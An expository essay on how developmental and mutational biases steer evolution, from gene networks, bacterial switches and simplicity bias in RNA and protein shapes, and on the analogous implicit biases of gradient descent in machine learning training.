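Schaerli and colleagues then introduced random mutations into the stretches of DNA that control the genes, and measured 234 mutants of the first network and 215 of the second. The stripe survived in 32.9 per cent of the first network's mutants and 45.5 per cent of the second's. Mutants of the first network that lost the stripe were about twice as likely to glow less as sugar increased (29.8 per cent of new phenotypes) as to glow more (15.4 per cent). In the second network, more of the new phenotypes glowed more as sugar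 increased (23.0 per cent) than glowed less (18.1 per cent).

In the first network, 8.2 per cent of mutants glowed equally at all concentrations, whereas none of the 215 mutants of the second network did. This difference is far too large to be due to sampling chance. Still, the true frequency in the second network could be as high as about 1.4 per cent, so the phenotype may be rare there rather than impossible.

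The wiring explains at least some of these preferences. In the first network, a mutation that disables the second gene removes the repression at low sugar concentrations, so the green gene is active at low concentrations and inactive at high ones. This is the pattern that mutations in the second gene most often produced.

This is unusually direct evidence that networks with the same output can produce different variants for selection to act on. It does not show whether those variants tend to be useful, because the circuits were engineered rather than shaped by a history of changing environments.

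### Bacteria that evolved a genetic switch

*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) provides the best experimental evidence so far that selection can bias variation in a useful direction. The researchers made the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* evolve back and forth between two forms. One form produces cellulose and grows as a mat on the surface of the liquid, and the other doesn't. Each lineage had six days to produce a mutant without cellulose, then three days to produce one with it, and the cycle repeated. If a lineage failed, the researchers replaced it with a copy of a successful one. They ran four groups of eight lineages each over about three years.

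One group died out at the 48th change. In two others, the winning lineages had lost a gene for DNA repair, which raised mutation rates across the genome 300-fold and 350-fold. Those bacteria produced more variants of every kind, with no bias towards useful ones.

The fourth group's overall mutation rate didn't rise, but most of its changes of form came to depend on a single regulatory gene. This gene has a sequence of seven DNA letters near its start, and mutations often added or removed a copy of this sequence. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so seven extra letters shift how the rest of the gene is read. This disables the gene, which switches cellulose production on. Losing the extra copy repairs the gene and switches production off again. Gaining two more copies does the same, because the three extra copies total 21 letters, a multiple of three.

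With five extra copies, the gene had mutations of this type about 10,000 times as often as it did in the ancestor. As the repeat mutations spread through the group, the share of lineages that failed at each change fell from 26 to 10 per cent.

Barnett and colleagues reconstructed how this happened. Before the repeats took over, a series of mutations alternately damaged the gene and compensated for the damage, often by making cells copy the gene into RNA more often. Each mutation produced the form that conditions favoured at the time. But more frequent copying also makes errors more likely, including the first duplication of the seven letters, so a change with an immediate benefit happened to make later adaptation easier.

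In a further test, 32 lineages with one extra copy had to change form every day in much smaller populations. Most made the first change by losing the copy, and all of these failed to make the second. After ten changes, the surviving lineages had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16.

Barnett and colleagues attribute the result to selection at two levels, on cells within a lineage and on lineages within a group. Without replacement of the failed lineages, all four groups would have died out early. In the simulations by Kouvaris and colleagues, by contrast, selection on current fitness was enough. Barnett and colleagues call their regime "contrived", but argue that disease-causing bacteria face a similar one under successive immune attacks. Many such bacteria carry repeated sequences of this kind in genes that affect their contact with the host.

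The experiment is weaker support for the 2018 argument than it may seem, because the evolved switch biases mutation rather than development, and both forms it produces are old ones. The bacteria evolved a way to return to earlier forms, which corresponds to the stored patterns of the four-trait network. The new combinations in the simulations still lack an equally good experimental counterpart.

The switch had one benefit beyond repetition. By changing form early, the lineage apparently gained time for other useful mutations to spread. During the six-day periods, 21 per cent of the changes that used the repeats came with a further mutation, compared with 6 per cent of other changes, and some of these extra mutations improved growth.

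### Bias in adaptive radiations

An adaptive radiation is a burst of new species from a common ancestor, usually after the ancestor reaches a new environment. More than 500 species of cichlid fish arose in Lake Victoria in roughly 10,000 years, and similar-looking cichlids have evolved independently in other African lakes. Uller suggests that developmental bias may help explain both the speed and the repetition. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* makes this case in detail. Related species inherit similar developmental systems, so they should produce similar variants. If selection favours those variants, evolution should be fast. The review cites work in which evolution was three to four times slower when selection was not aligned with the direction in which traits varied most.

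But similar lakes also impose similar selection, which could produce the same repetition even if variation were isotropic. Knowing what the ancestor's development tended to produce before the radiation began would help separate the effects of selection from those of developmental bias.

Marine sticklebacks have repeatedly colonised lakes and evolved into bottom-feeding fish with short jaws and open-water fish with longer ones. According to Parsons, McWhinnie and colleagues (2019), in *Does phenotypic plasticity initiate developmental bias?*, present-day marine sticklebacks, which stand in for the ancestors, develop in very similar directions when researchers raise them in conditions like those of the two habitats. The bias therefore seems to exist in fish that have never lived in a lake.

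But Parsons and colleagues point out that lake fish have bred with marine fish, and that gene variants that help in fresh water persist at low frequency in the sea. The marine fish's response may therefore come from earlier adaptation in lakes. That would weaken the claim that an unselected bias started the radiation, but it would fit Uller's argument, because the bias would then be a remnant of past selection. It would still be unclear whether the remnant lies in the connections between genes or only in a stock of useful gene variants, which ordinary population genetics can explain without gene networks.

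Ants provide a clearer case of a dormant developmental programme. A few species of *Pheidole* have "supersoldiers", workers with enormous heads that block the nest entrance during raids. When researchers treated larvae of other *Pheidole* species with a chemical that mimics a growth hormone, a third of the species tested produced supersoldiers. This is good evidence that a species can retain the ability to develop a complex form long after it last produced that form, but the experiment doesn't show how often evolution brings such a form back.

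The evidence on how long biases last is also mixed. The review cites an analysis in which heritable variation had a broadly similar structure in 74 per cent of comparisons between populations, species, sexes or treatments. In rodents, evolution followed the direction of greatest heritable variation for 6.5 million years and then departed from it. Many studies have found a similar alignment in other groups, though there are counter-examples. In *Anolis* lizards and *Onthophagus* dung beetles, the alignment seems to have lasted for tens of millions of years. A bias could well have sped up the early stages of some radiations, but nobody has compared enough lineages with and without a suitable bias to say how much it contributed.

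### Who gets the credit

If past selection produced the bias, a sceptic can credit selection for it. Selection would then influence the direction of evolution twice, first by shaping development and later by sorting the resulting variants, and development would only store the first effect.

This is partly right, because past selection is why the favoured variants tend to be useful in these models and in the *Pseudomonas* experiment. The synthetic circuits show that a bias can exist without a history of selection, but nothing made their variants suit a particular environment. Uller accepts that selection keeps its usual role and claims only that developmental bias also helps determine the outcome.

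The history of selection alone is not enough to work out the bias, so the objection is wrong if it implies otherwise. In the simulations, the same three environments led to quite different biases depending on how fast they alternated and on the fitness penalty for connections. The two synthetic circuits both produce a green stripe, so selection for the stripe would not distinguish between them, yet their mutants differ. Four groups of bacteria went through the same regime, and only one evolved the switch. To predict what a population will produce next, a biologist needs to know how its development works now, whatever brought it about.

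### When new environments stop resembling old ones

A bias towards formerly useful variants helps only if those variants become useful again. Uller makes this point, and expects adapting to catastrophes to be hard because development does not easily produce anything distinctively new.

The four-trait network produces each of its two stored patterns half the time and never produces the other 14. Let p be the probability that a new environment favours either of the stored patterns. The chance that a random embryo has the right pattern is then p/2, compared with 1/16 if all patterns were equally common. The bias therefore helps when p is greater than 1/8 and hurts when p is smaller. If a new environment is equally likely to favour any of the 16 patterns, p is 1/8 and the bias brings no advantage on average, so any benefit comes from regularity in the environment.

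Generalization widens the range of environments in which a bias helps, but that range is still limited. In the most successful simulations by Kouvaris and colleagues, populations ended up producing only the 16 combinations of whole features, out of 65,536 possible patterns of the 16 traits. Each combination, including those that selection had never favoured, was therefore about 4,096 times as common as it would have been if all patterns were equally likely. If an environment called for half the traits of a wing and half the traits of its absence, the same population could not produce that pattern until the connections themselves changed, and in these simulations the connections mutate far more slowly than the starting activities do.

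## Simple molecular shapes that mutation produces often

Past selection produced the useful biases in the gene-network simulations, but some biases arise without it. Because of how molecules fold and bind, random genetic sequences produce certain shapes far more often than others. Arthur's argument left open whether populations usually have the variants they need or must wait for them, and whether this kind of bias can direct evolution depends on the answer.

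### Which variant arrives first

Stoltzfus (2018), in *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause*, traces the doubts about mutation to Ronald Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane, two founders of population genetics. Around 1930 they argued that mutation is too weak to direct evolution. For example, a variant that lowers its carriers' fitness by 1 per cent and arises once in ten million gene copies levels off at about one in 100,000 of the population, where selection removes it as fast as mutation adds it. Mutation alone therefore cannot make it common. Fisher concluded that theories in which the control of mutation directs evolution "must be set aside". The 1985 group that defined developmental constraint still described this as the general view, though they thought it deserved another look.

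Yampolsky and Stoltzfus (2001) pointed out in *Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution* that Fisher and Haldane assumed in their argument that the competing variants were already present. If they are not, mutation also determines which one selection can act on first.

Suppose variant A has an advantage of 0.02 and arises at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per gene copy per generation, while variant B has an advantage of only 0.01 but arises at a rate of 10⁻⁷. In a population of 1,000 animals with two copies of the gene each, a new B appears about once in 5,000 generations. The probability that a useful new variant escapes chance loss is about twice its advantage, which is 1 in 50 for B. A successful B therefore appears about once in 250,000 generations. A new A appears once in 50,000 generations and escapes 1 time in 25, so a successful A takes about 1.25 million generations.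 The odds that B spreads first are:

(10⁻⁷ / 10⁻⁸) × (0.01 / 0.02) = 10 × ½ = 5

B then takes over in roughly 1,500 generations, so A has little time to catch up. A, the better variant, usually loses, even though selection favours it throughout and neither mutation rate is high.

Stoltzfus reports simulations in which the selective advantages varied 200-fold while their ratio stayed the same, and the odds did not change. If mutation and selection were opposing forces, stronger selection should have reduced the effect of the mutation bias.

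The result weakens when both variants are already common. A then gains about 1 per cent on B every generation, which compounds to a roughly 20,000-fold gain over 1,000 generations. In simulations with 1,000 individuals, mutation bias had practically no effect if each variant started at a frequency of just 0.5 per cent.

Extremely large populations behave similarly. Among a billion bacteria, with one copy of the gene each, A would arise about ten times per generation and B a hundred times. Both would start spreading almost at once, and A would then outgrow B. In Stoltzfus's simulations of up to a million individuals, the simple formula was less accurate for larger populations, but mutation bias still affected the outcome.

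Even after B has taken over, A may replace it if A is still an improvement. The bias has a lasting effect if having B makes A useless or harmful, as can happen when a fitness landscape has several peaks.

There is good evidence for this, at least for mutations in DNA. Some single-letter changes, called transitions, tend to occur more often than others, called transversions. Stoltzfus and a colleague collected cases in which separate populations had adapted through the same mutations. In 389 such events from laboratory experiments, transitions were four to seven times as common as expected without mutation bias. In 231 events from nature, they were two to three times as common. The two kinds of change have similar effects on fitness, so selection is an unlikely explanation.

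Svensson objected in 2022 that mutation bias is unlikely to overpower selection except under special conditions, such as small populations or weak selection. Cano, Couce and colleagues reply in *Misrepresenting biases in arrival* that the models require neither. They also cite an experiment in which strains of *Escherichia coli* with different mutation biases evolved resistance to the same antibiotic through different mutations, which matched their biases. This is strong evidence that the biases caused the difference. But Svensson's conditions also include limited existing variation, and Stoltzfus's own simulations support that part of the objection.

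The same arithmetic applies to developmental bias when several mutations lead to one phenotype. Stoltzfus's simplest example is the genetic code, which matches three-letter stretches of DNA to the building blocks of proteins. The triplet GAT gives aspartate. Either of two single-letter changes, to GAA or GAG, gives glutamate, but only one, to GTT, gives valine. If all mutations are equally likely, glutamate arises twice as often as valine.

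### Many sequences for one shape

The inequality can be much greater for whole molecules. RNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical letter, and it folds as letters in different parts of the chain pair up. A chain of 30 letters has about 10¹⁸ possible sequences but only about three million possible pairing patterns, and the sequences are distributed very unevenly among them. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) report in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* that, for chains of 55 letters, half of all sequences fold into fewer than 0.1 per cent of the patterns.

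Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, asked whether the common shapes are also the simple ones, and whether they are common in nature. They measured simplicity differently in different systems:

| System | Phenotype | Measure of complexity |
|---|---|---|
| RNA | Pattern of paired letters | Size of the pattern's description after compression |
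| Protein complexes | How the proteins in a cluster bind together | Number of distinct binding surfaces needed |
| Yeast gene network | Rise and fall of a protein complex over a cell cycle | Size of the curve's description after compression |

A compression program shortens a description by exploiting repeated patterns, so a regular shape compresses well and an irregular one doesn't.

The RNA test is the most convincing, because researchers can fold random sequences by computer and compare them with natural ones. Johnston and colleagues took 40,554 natural sequences of 30 letters, which folded into 17,603 patterns. The frequencies of these patterns in nature correlated at 0.71 with their frequencies among random sequences, and simpler patterns were more common in both sets. At 100 letters, natural patterns hardly ever repeat, so the researchers grouped them by the broad arrangement of their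 paired regions. The correlation also held with this broader grouping, at 0.92, though across only 16 groups.

These RNAs have functions in cells, so selection has certainly acted on them. The correlation doesn't show that the bias overrode selection, since any of a large number of shapes may often have worked well enough. Selection also seems to have left traces. *Random and Natural Non-Coding RNA Have Similar Structural Motif Patterns* reports that the two kinds of RNA differ in their numbers of bulges, loops and bonds, despite the similarity described in its title.

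The evidence from protein complexes is less direct. Johnston and colleagues sorted 34,287 known complexes by how their parts bind. Those with six parts were much more symmetrical than the full set of possible six-part arrangements. A symmetrical complex takes less information to specify, because six identical proteins can form a ring using one kind of bond, while an irregular cluster may need many kinds. But selection might have favoured symmetry itself, and the researchers had no random sample of real protein sequences to compare the known complexes with.

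They used a simpler model instead, in which square tiles stick together if the labels on their edges match. A binary genome specifies the labels. In simulated evolution, every shape made of 16 tiles had the same fitness. There are 13,079,255 such shapes, and the 17 most symmetrical made up about 30 per cent of those that took over a population, which is about 230,000 times their share of the possible shapes. Selection for 16 tiles cannot explain why so many of the shapes were symmetrical.

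Shape frequencies in the evolving populations closely matched those among 100 million random genomes. The relation between frequency and complexity was also similar when Johnston and colleagues gave each shape a random fitness. The first-arrival argument predicts this for such large biases. If one shape arises a million times as often as another, the rarer shape needs roughly a million times the advantage to be equally likely to spread first. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, found a similar effect in simulated populations, where a phenotype's frequency among genotypes largely determined how long it took to first appear.

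The relation between frequency and complexity in real protein complexes closely matched the one in the tile model. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that the closeness of the match is probably partly chance, but they conclude that bias is the main explanation for the symmetry of proteins. Their conclusion seems plausible, but it rests on an analogy with square tiles. The database also contains only complexes whose structures researchers have determined, and symmetrical ones could be easier to study.

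Johnston and colleagues ran a model of the yeast cell cycle with five million random settings of its 156 parameters. Simple curves were the most common among those the model produced, and the curve of normal yeast was both the simplest and the most common. This is even weaker evidence about evolution, because it is a single natural example and many of the other curves might not let a yeast cell divide properly.

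### Why complex shapes cannot be common

The Kolmogorov complexity of a pattern is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose a monkey types at random on a keyboard with M keys. It has a 1 in M¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of typing a particular string of 1,000 digits. But if the string is 01 repeated 500 times, a 21-character instruction can produce it, and the monkey has a 1 in M²¹ chance of typing that instruction. Johnston and colleagues argue that genomes resemble instructions in this respect.

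A hypothetical genome of 20 binary digits shows why some shapes appear more often than others. Shape X requires particular values for five digits, and the other 15 can have any value, so 2¹⁵, or 32,768, genomes produce it. Shape Y requires particular values for 15 digits, so only 2⁵, or 32, genomes produce it. Y is 1,024 times rarer because it requires particular values for ten more digits.

Dingle and colleagues put this in a general form:

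P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b)

Here P(x) is the probability that a random genotype produces shape x, K(x) is the approximate length in bits (binary digits) of the shortest description of x, and a and b are constants for the system. If a = 1, ten more bits of description lower the bound 1,024-fold. In practice a is often smaller. For RNA of 55 letters it was 0.32, so ten more bits lowered the bound only about nine-fold.

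The reasoning behind the bound also shows why it rules out common complex shapes but not rare simple ones. Anyone who knew the folding rules could in principle fold every genotype, list the resulting shapes and give the most common ones the shortest binary codes. A shape with probability 1/8 would need a code of about four digits. The folding rules and the code would together fully describe the shape. So if the rules are short, every common shape has a short description, and a complex shape cannot be common. But a shape with a short description can still be rare, because the description may have nothing to do with how the molecule folds.

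The bound is therefore an upper limit on a shape's probability, and many simple shapes are far less probable than it allows. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* finds that these shapes come from unusually simple genotypes, which are few. A random genotype will still usually produce a shape whose probability is near the limit, because such shapes account for most genotypes. The bound also allows random genotypes to produce complex shapes as often as simple ones. This can happen if each complex shape is a thousand times rarer than each simple one, but there are a thousand times as many complex shapes.

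The proof concerns true Kolmogorov complexity, which no general method can compute. Dingle and colleagues replaced it with compressed length and adjusted a and b to account for the difference. They tested the formula on RNA and on models of plant growth, a biological clock and financial trading, and it worked well. Later researchers have applied it to neural networks.

The bound fails when the rules that convert genotypes into phenotypes contain a lot of information. Dingle and colleagues built a model in which these rules are a large table of random positive and negative numbers. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of phenotypes accounted for more than half of the genotypes, but these phenotypes were no simpler than the rest. This limits how far the bound applies to development, because the simulated gene networks of Watson and Kouvaris are also tables of connection strengths. An evolved network with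 many specific connections might produce a complex form from its past more often than a simple new one.

### From one shape to the next

Real populations don't start from random genotypes. They start from an existing form, and a mutation usually changes only a small part of the genotype. Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, tested a version of the bound for this situation:

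P(x→y) ≤ 2^(−aK(y|x) − b)

P(x→y) is the probability that a mutation turns form x into form y, and K(y|x) is the extra information needed to describe y for someone who already knows x. The researchers estimate K(y|x) by subtracting the complexity of x from the complexity of x and y together. Suppose a = 1, b = 0 and y takes 30 bits to describe from scratch. The probability that a random genotype produces y is then at most about one in a billion. If describing y takes only five extra bits once the present form x is known, the probability that a mutation produces y from x is at most 1 in 32.

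Mutation can therefore be likely to produce either a form similar to the current one or a simple form. Simple forms may be easy to reach from almost any starting form, but a complex form is easy to reach only from forms that resemble it. Two lineages with the same rules of development can tend to produce different variants because they start from different forms. Mutation can also leave a complex form unchanged, since the form most similar to it is itself.

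Dingle and colleagues tested this on five models by mutating many genotypes and counting the results. More complex changes were generally rarer. The average rank correlation between extra complexity and probability was −0.84 in a model of seal teeth that used the number of cusps as its measure, −0.47 in a model of a biological clock, and −0.21 in a version of the random-table model. The last correlation is weak, but it shows that the starting form can matter even where simple forms have no general advantage. The evidence from a simplified model of protein folding was inconclusive. The researchers could rarely predict how steeply the probabilities fell, so the bound is more useful for judging which of two changes is more likely than for estimating their probabilities.

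Despite Salazar-Ciudad's objection, they keep the word "bias" for cases in which uniformly random mutations produce some phenotypes more often than others. They also point out that, unlike the pattern of toe loss in frogs and salamanders, this bias is partly predictable without looking at evolutionary history. Selection presumably cannot change the bound that information imposes, but it might change how far below that bound a particular form lies, which leaves some room for the evolved biases that Uller describes.

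### Teeth, brains and the step to whole bodies

Teeth are a useful test because researchers know something about both their development and their evolution. In the seal model, random settings produce simple teeth more often than complex ones. In experiments on real teeth, mutations and disturbances of development also simplify a tooth more often than they make it more complex. Yet Dingle and colleagues note that teeth seem to have become more complex in most groups of mammals, probably because of diet and the need for upper and lower teeth to fit together. Selection has apparently driven tooth evolution against the bias for a very long time, though the bias may have slowed the change. Some lineages' teeth became simpler after selection relaxed, as expected from the bias.

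Ocklenburg and Mundorf raised a similar point about brains in a 2022 letter, *Symmetry and asymmetry in biological structures*. They found the argument of Johnston and colleagues compelling but "too one-sided". In one large study of human brains, 91.1 per cent of cortical regions differed in surface area between left and right, and 76.5 per cent differed in thickness. Ocklenburg and Mundorf argue that selection should favour asymmetry because it saves energy by avoiding duplication, helps animals do several things at once and stops the brain's two halves from interfering with each other.

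Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf*, see no reason to disagree. They add that symmetry is only one kind of simplicity. A short set of repeated instructions can produce the branching of lungs and blood vessels, which need not be symmetrical. Ocklenburg and Mundorf's letter is a good argument against explaining form by bias alone, but it isn't evidence against the bias itself, because selection could favour asymmetrical brains even if mutation more often produced symmetrical ones.

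The reply makes two predictions about how bias and selection combine. Earlier forms should be simpler than later ones, because lineages need time to find rare variants, and random mutations should tend to simplify structures. The first prediction is a weak test, because a lineage that starts out simple has more room to gain complexity than to lose it, whatever its bias. The second is a better test, and the experiments on teeth support it. But mutations might also simplify a complex organ because it has many parts that can fail, so these experiments don't specifically confirm the mathematical bound.

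Nobody yet knows how far the molecular results extend to whole bodies. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the same bias toward simplicity in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, branching figures that a computer program grows from a few numerical genes. It also cautions that clear evidence from real development will be harder to get, because biologists have less tractable models and less data for development than for RNA. Johnston and colleagues suggest a more basic limit. When many genes affect a trait, as they do for much of an animal's form, its variation may be closer to isotropic, and populations tend to have plenty of it already.

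## Gradient descent on a problem with many exact solutions

RNA folding favours simple shapes because more sequences produce them. Gradient descent can favour some solutions for another reason, the way it moves from its starting point, and a model with two adjustable weights is enough to show this. The model multiplies its two inputs by the weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. It has a single training example, with inputs (2, 1) and a target of 2, so the loss is:

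L = ½(2w₁ + w₂ − 2)²

The loss is zero everywhere on the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 2, so there are many exact solutions, including (1, 0), (0.8, 0.4), (0, 2) and (1.5, −1). They all fit the training example but give different predictions on new data. For the inputs (0, 1), for instance, they predict 0, 0.4, 2 and −1. Since the loss is the same for all of them, the one that training reaches depends on the procedure, the starting point and how the engineer wrote the model.

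### Training the weights directly

The algebra is easiest for continuous gradient descent, the limit in which the steps become infinitely small. Let e = 2 − 2w₁ − w₂ be the residual, the amount by which the output falls short of the target. The weights then change at these rates:

dw₁/dt = 2e and dw₂/dt = e

w₁ always changes twice as fast as w₂. A run that starts at (0, 0) therefore keeps w₁ at twice w₂ until it meets the line of exact solutions at (0.8, 0.4), which is the exact solution nearest the start.

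*Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan et al., 2023) gives the general argument for linear regression. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the weights can move only in the directions those inputs span. From a given start, they can therefore reach only one exact solution. A different start can lead to a different solution, and a run from (1, −1.25), for example, ends at (1.5, −1).

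### Training their square roots

Now suppose the engineer writes w₁ as u₁² and w₂ as u₂², and trains u₁ and u₂ instead. The loss formula and the training example stay the same. But a small change in uᵢ changes wᵢ by 2uᵢ times as much, and by the chain rule the slope of the loss along uᵢ is also 2uᵢ times the slope along wᵢ. The two factors multiply to 4uᵢ², which is 4wᵢ, so:

dwᵢ/dt = 4 · wᵢ · xᵢ · e

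Here xᵢ is the input, 2 for the first weight and 1 for the second. Dividing by wᵢ shows that w₁ grows at twice the percentage rate of w₂. By the time w₂ has grown by a factor of k, w₁ has grown by a factor of k².

This is enough to find the endpoint. If u starts at (0.01, 0.01), both weights start at 0.0001. Training stops when 2(0.0001k²) + 0.0001k = 2, which gives k ≈ 99.75 and weights of about (0.995, 0.010). The same calculation gives the other endpoints in the table.

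| What the engineer trains | Start | Final weights (w₁, w₂) |
|---|---|---|
| w | (0, 0) | (0.8, 0.4) |
| u | (0.01, 0.01) | (0.995, 0.010) |
| u | (1, 1) | (0.61, 0.78) |
| u | (0.001, 0.5) | (0.00006, 2.00) |
| u | (0.01, 0) | (1, 0) |

Gerbelot and colleagues analyse a version that writes each weight as the difference of two squares, which also allows negative weights. If all the trained values start equal and very small, training approaches the exact solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, here (1, 0). If they start equal and very large, it approaches the exact solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, here (0.8, 0.4). In the worked example, starting at 0.01 gives (0.995, 0.010) again, and starting at 1 is large enough to give about (0.80, 0.39).

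The initial weights can greatly affect how well a solution generalizes. Gerbelot and colleagues describe a problem with 100 training examples and 1,000 inputs, only five of which affect the answer. Starting from small weights leads to solutions that use few inputs and predict new data well, while starting from large weights leads to solutions that spread the weight over many inputs and predict badly.

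### What is impossible and what is merely disfavoured

When the engineer trains u, the absence of (1.5, −1) is a pure restriction. No real number has a square of −1, so no starting point or amount of training can produce that solution.

A weight that starts at exactly zero is also restricted, but only from that starting value. If w₂ starts at zero, the factor 4w₂ is zero, so w₂ never moves and (1, 0) is the only exact solution training can reach. Starting u₂ at 0.000001 removes the restriction but hardly changes the result. If u₁ starts at 0.01, w₂ ends at about 10⁻¹⁰, and an engineer who saw only the final weights could easily mistake a strong preference for an impossibility.

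The other results in the table are examples of direction. Training can reach every exact solution with two positive weights, but it reaches some from far more starting points than others. The second weight ends up supplying more than half of the output only if u₂² starts above about 1.41 times the size of u₁. If the engineer draws both starting values from a bell curve centred on zero, this happens in about 0.6 per cent of runs with a standard deviation of 0.01 and about 37 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.

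The directional bias remains when the restriction is removed. The version with differences of squares can represent (1.5, −1), but gradient descent from equal starting values still makes both weights positive.

### The factor 4wᵢ and the matrix G

In the equation Δz = Gβ, which describes how traits respond to selection, G scales the response to the slope β. The factors 4w₁ and 4w₂ likewise scale each weight's response to the slope of the loss. If u starts at (0.001, 0.5), the factors are 0.000004 and 1, so the second weight responds 250,000 times as much to an equal slope. A weight whose factor is zero does not respond, just as a trait with no heritable variation does not respond to selection.

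Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, puts evolution and many training methods into one equation:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is usually the slope of performance, the matrix M scales the response to it, b is any change added to that response, and ξ is noise. For natural selection, M is the matrix of variances and covariances. Frank presents the equation as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. Results about M can therefore carry over from one field to the other, but the shared form isn't evidence that evolution and training behave alike.

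The scaling comes from different sources in the two cases. G reflects variation among individuals, and mutation can restore variation that a population has lost. In the worked example, the scaling factor depends on the weight itself, so a weight at zero stays there permanently. A weight becomes more responsive as it grows, so a small early lead can become a large one.

The scaling also affects the endpoint more here than G does in the simple wing example, which has one best form. In the wing example, a population with some variation in every direction eventually reaches the peak whatever its G. The worked example has a line of equally good solutions, and training stops at the first one it reaches, so the relative speeds at which the two weights change determine which solution that is.

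The factor can even stop training before it reaches a solution. If the target were −2, squared weights could never produce it. They would shrink towards (0, 0), where both factors are zero, and training would stall at a loss of 2 even though the slope of the loss along w would still be steep. A population can stall in the same way when its development produces no variation in the direction that selection favours.

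### Steering and an added push

The factor 4wᵢ steers training by changing how strongly each weight responds to the error. A push, represented by b in Frank's equation, adds a separate movement. In *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, Barrett and Dherin (2020) found such a push in ordinary gradient descent, which takes steps of finite size.

During a time η, continuous gradient descent keeps adjusting its direction as the slope changes. A single step of size η uses the slope at the start throughout. To a first approximation, the two end up apart by (η²/2)H∇L, where H is the matrix of the loss's curvatures. Since H∇L is half the gradient of ||∇L||², gradient descent stays closer to the continuous path of a slightly different loss:

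L + (η/4)||∇L||²

The added term penalizes places where the loss is steep. It is zero at every exact solution, so it doesn't change the set of exact solutions, but it can change which one training reaches. Barrett and Dherin prove that the approximation holds for moderate step sizes, and that within this range the term doesn't help training escape a local minimum.

When the engineer trains w directly in the worked example, ||∇L||² equals 10L. The correction therefore multiplies the whole loss by 1 + 2.5η, which speeds training up slightly and leaves the endpoint at (0.8, 0.4). This shows that a correction term doesn't always change the direction of training.

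When the engineer trains u, the correction becomes 2ηL(4w₁ + w₂). Among exact solutions, 4w₁ + w₂ is smallest at (0, 2), so the push favours the second weight, whereas small equal starts steer training towards the first. The effect is easy to check without the approximation. Continuous training keeps w₁/w₂² constant. A finite step multiplies that ratio by:

[(1 + 4ηe) / (1 + 2ηe)²]²

The denominator (1 + 2ηe)² equals 1 + 4ηe + 4η²e², so for small steps the ratio falls whether the output is too low or too high. But the fall is small. With a step size of 0.01 and a start at (0.01, 0.01), the final w₂ rises from about 0.0100 to 0.0108.

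Whether finite steps favour gentle slopes depends on the training method. Adam, a widely used method, adjusts the step for each parameter according to that parameter's recent gradients. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) shows that Adam's correction involves the sum of the gradients' absolute sizes instead of their squares, and typically works against reducing that sum.

### What average training paths add

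Barrett and Dherin's correction describes stable training, but full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step, is often unstable. The sharpness of the loss tends to rise during training until it reaches the limit of 2/η. The loss then oscillates but continues to fall over longer periods.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain this by averaging over the swings. When the parameters swing across a valley, the average gradient contains an extra part that points towards greater sharpness. A step against the gradient therefore also reduces sharpness. The average path follows:

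dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

S is the sharpness and σ² is the variance of the swings. Only one value of σ² holds the sharpness at its limit, so the researchers can calculate σ² without following each swing. In one run, an image network trained with a step size of 0.01 reached the sharpness limit of 200 after about 2,900 steps. From then on, the researchers' average path stayed close to the network's actual path, while the path of continuous gradient descent moved away from it.

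Cohen and colleagues also tested the Barrett–Dherin correction. It slightly improved the prediction while training was stable, when the simple continuous path was already accurate. It failed once the swings began, which is when most of the difference between finite-step and continuous training arose.

The worked example has a similar limit. For the trained values u, the sharpness at an exact solution is 8 + 8w₁, which ranges from 8 at (0, 2) to 16 at (1, 0). With a step size of 0.15, the limit on sharpness is about 13.3, so gradient descent can settle only where w₁ is at most two-thirds. An engineer might choose this step size only for speed, but it rules out the endpoint (0.995, 0.010), which continuous training reaches from a small equal start.

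These results also complicate the contrast between steering and pushing, because the same movement can count as either, depending on how one writes the equation. Cohen and colleagues show that when one direction is at the limit, the average path is the same as if training removed the part of the gradient that would increase the sharpness. Written this way, the movement is steering, much like the effect of a G with no variation in one direction.

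The derivation is informal, but it predicted training accurately in several types of network, including transformers. Most of these networks were small and trained on about 1,000 examples, and all used smooth units and full-batch training. There is still no equivalent theory for the usual method, which trains on small random batches.

The work also weakens the evidence from an experiment that seemed to support the earlier correction. Barrett and Dherin added a stronger gradient penalty to the loss and found better performance on new images. But such a penalty also lowers the sharpness at which swings begin. If the penalty is as large as the built-in correction, swings at a step size of 0.01 begin at a sharpness of about 124 instead of 200. The improvement may therefore come from the lower sharpness.

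*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (May 2026) infers such pushes from recorded training paths instead of deriving them from theory. It uses the Barrett–Dherin correction for calibration, since the size of that correction is known in advance. Such methods could be useful for large networks in which nobody can derive the push from theory.

### The widest margin, approached slowly

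In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied logistic regression on two classes that a flat boundary can separate. They proved that gradient descent from any starting point approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example.

Once every example is on the correct side of the boundary, larger weights always reduce the logistic loss further, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction matters. An example with score s contributes roughly e^(−s) to the gradient, so one with a score of 5 contributes about 148 times as much as one with a score of 10. As the weights grow, the scores spread further apart, until the examples nearest the boundary determine the direction almost alone. The starting point's influence fades because it stays limited while the weights grow.

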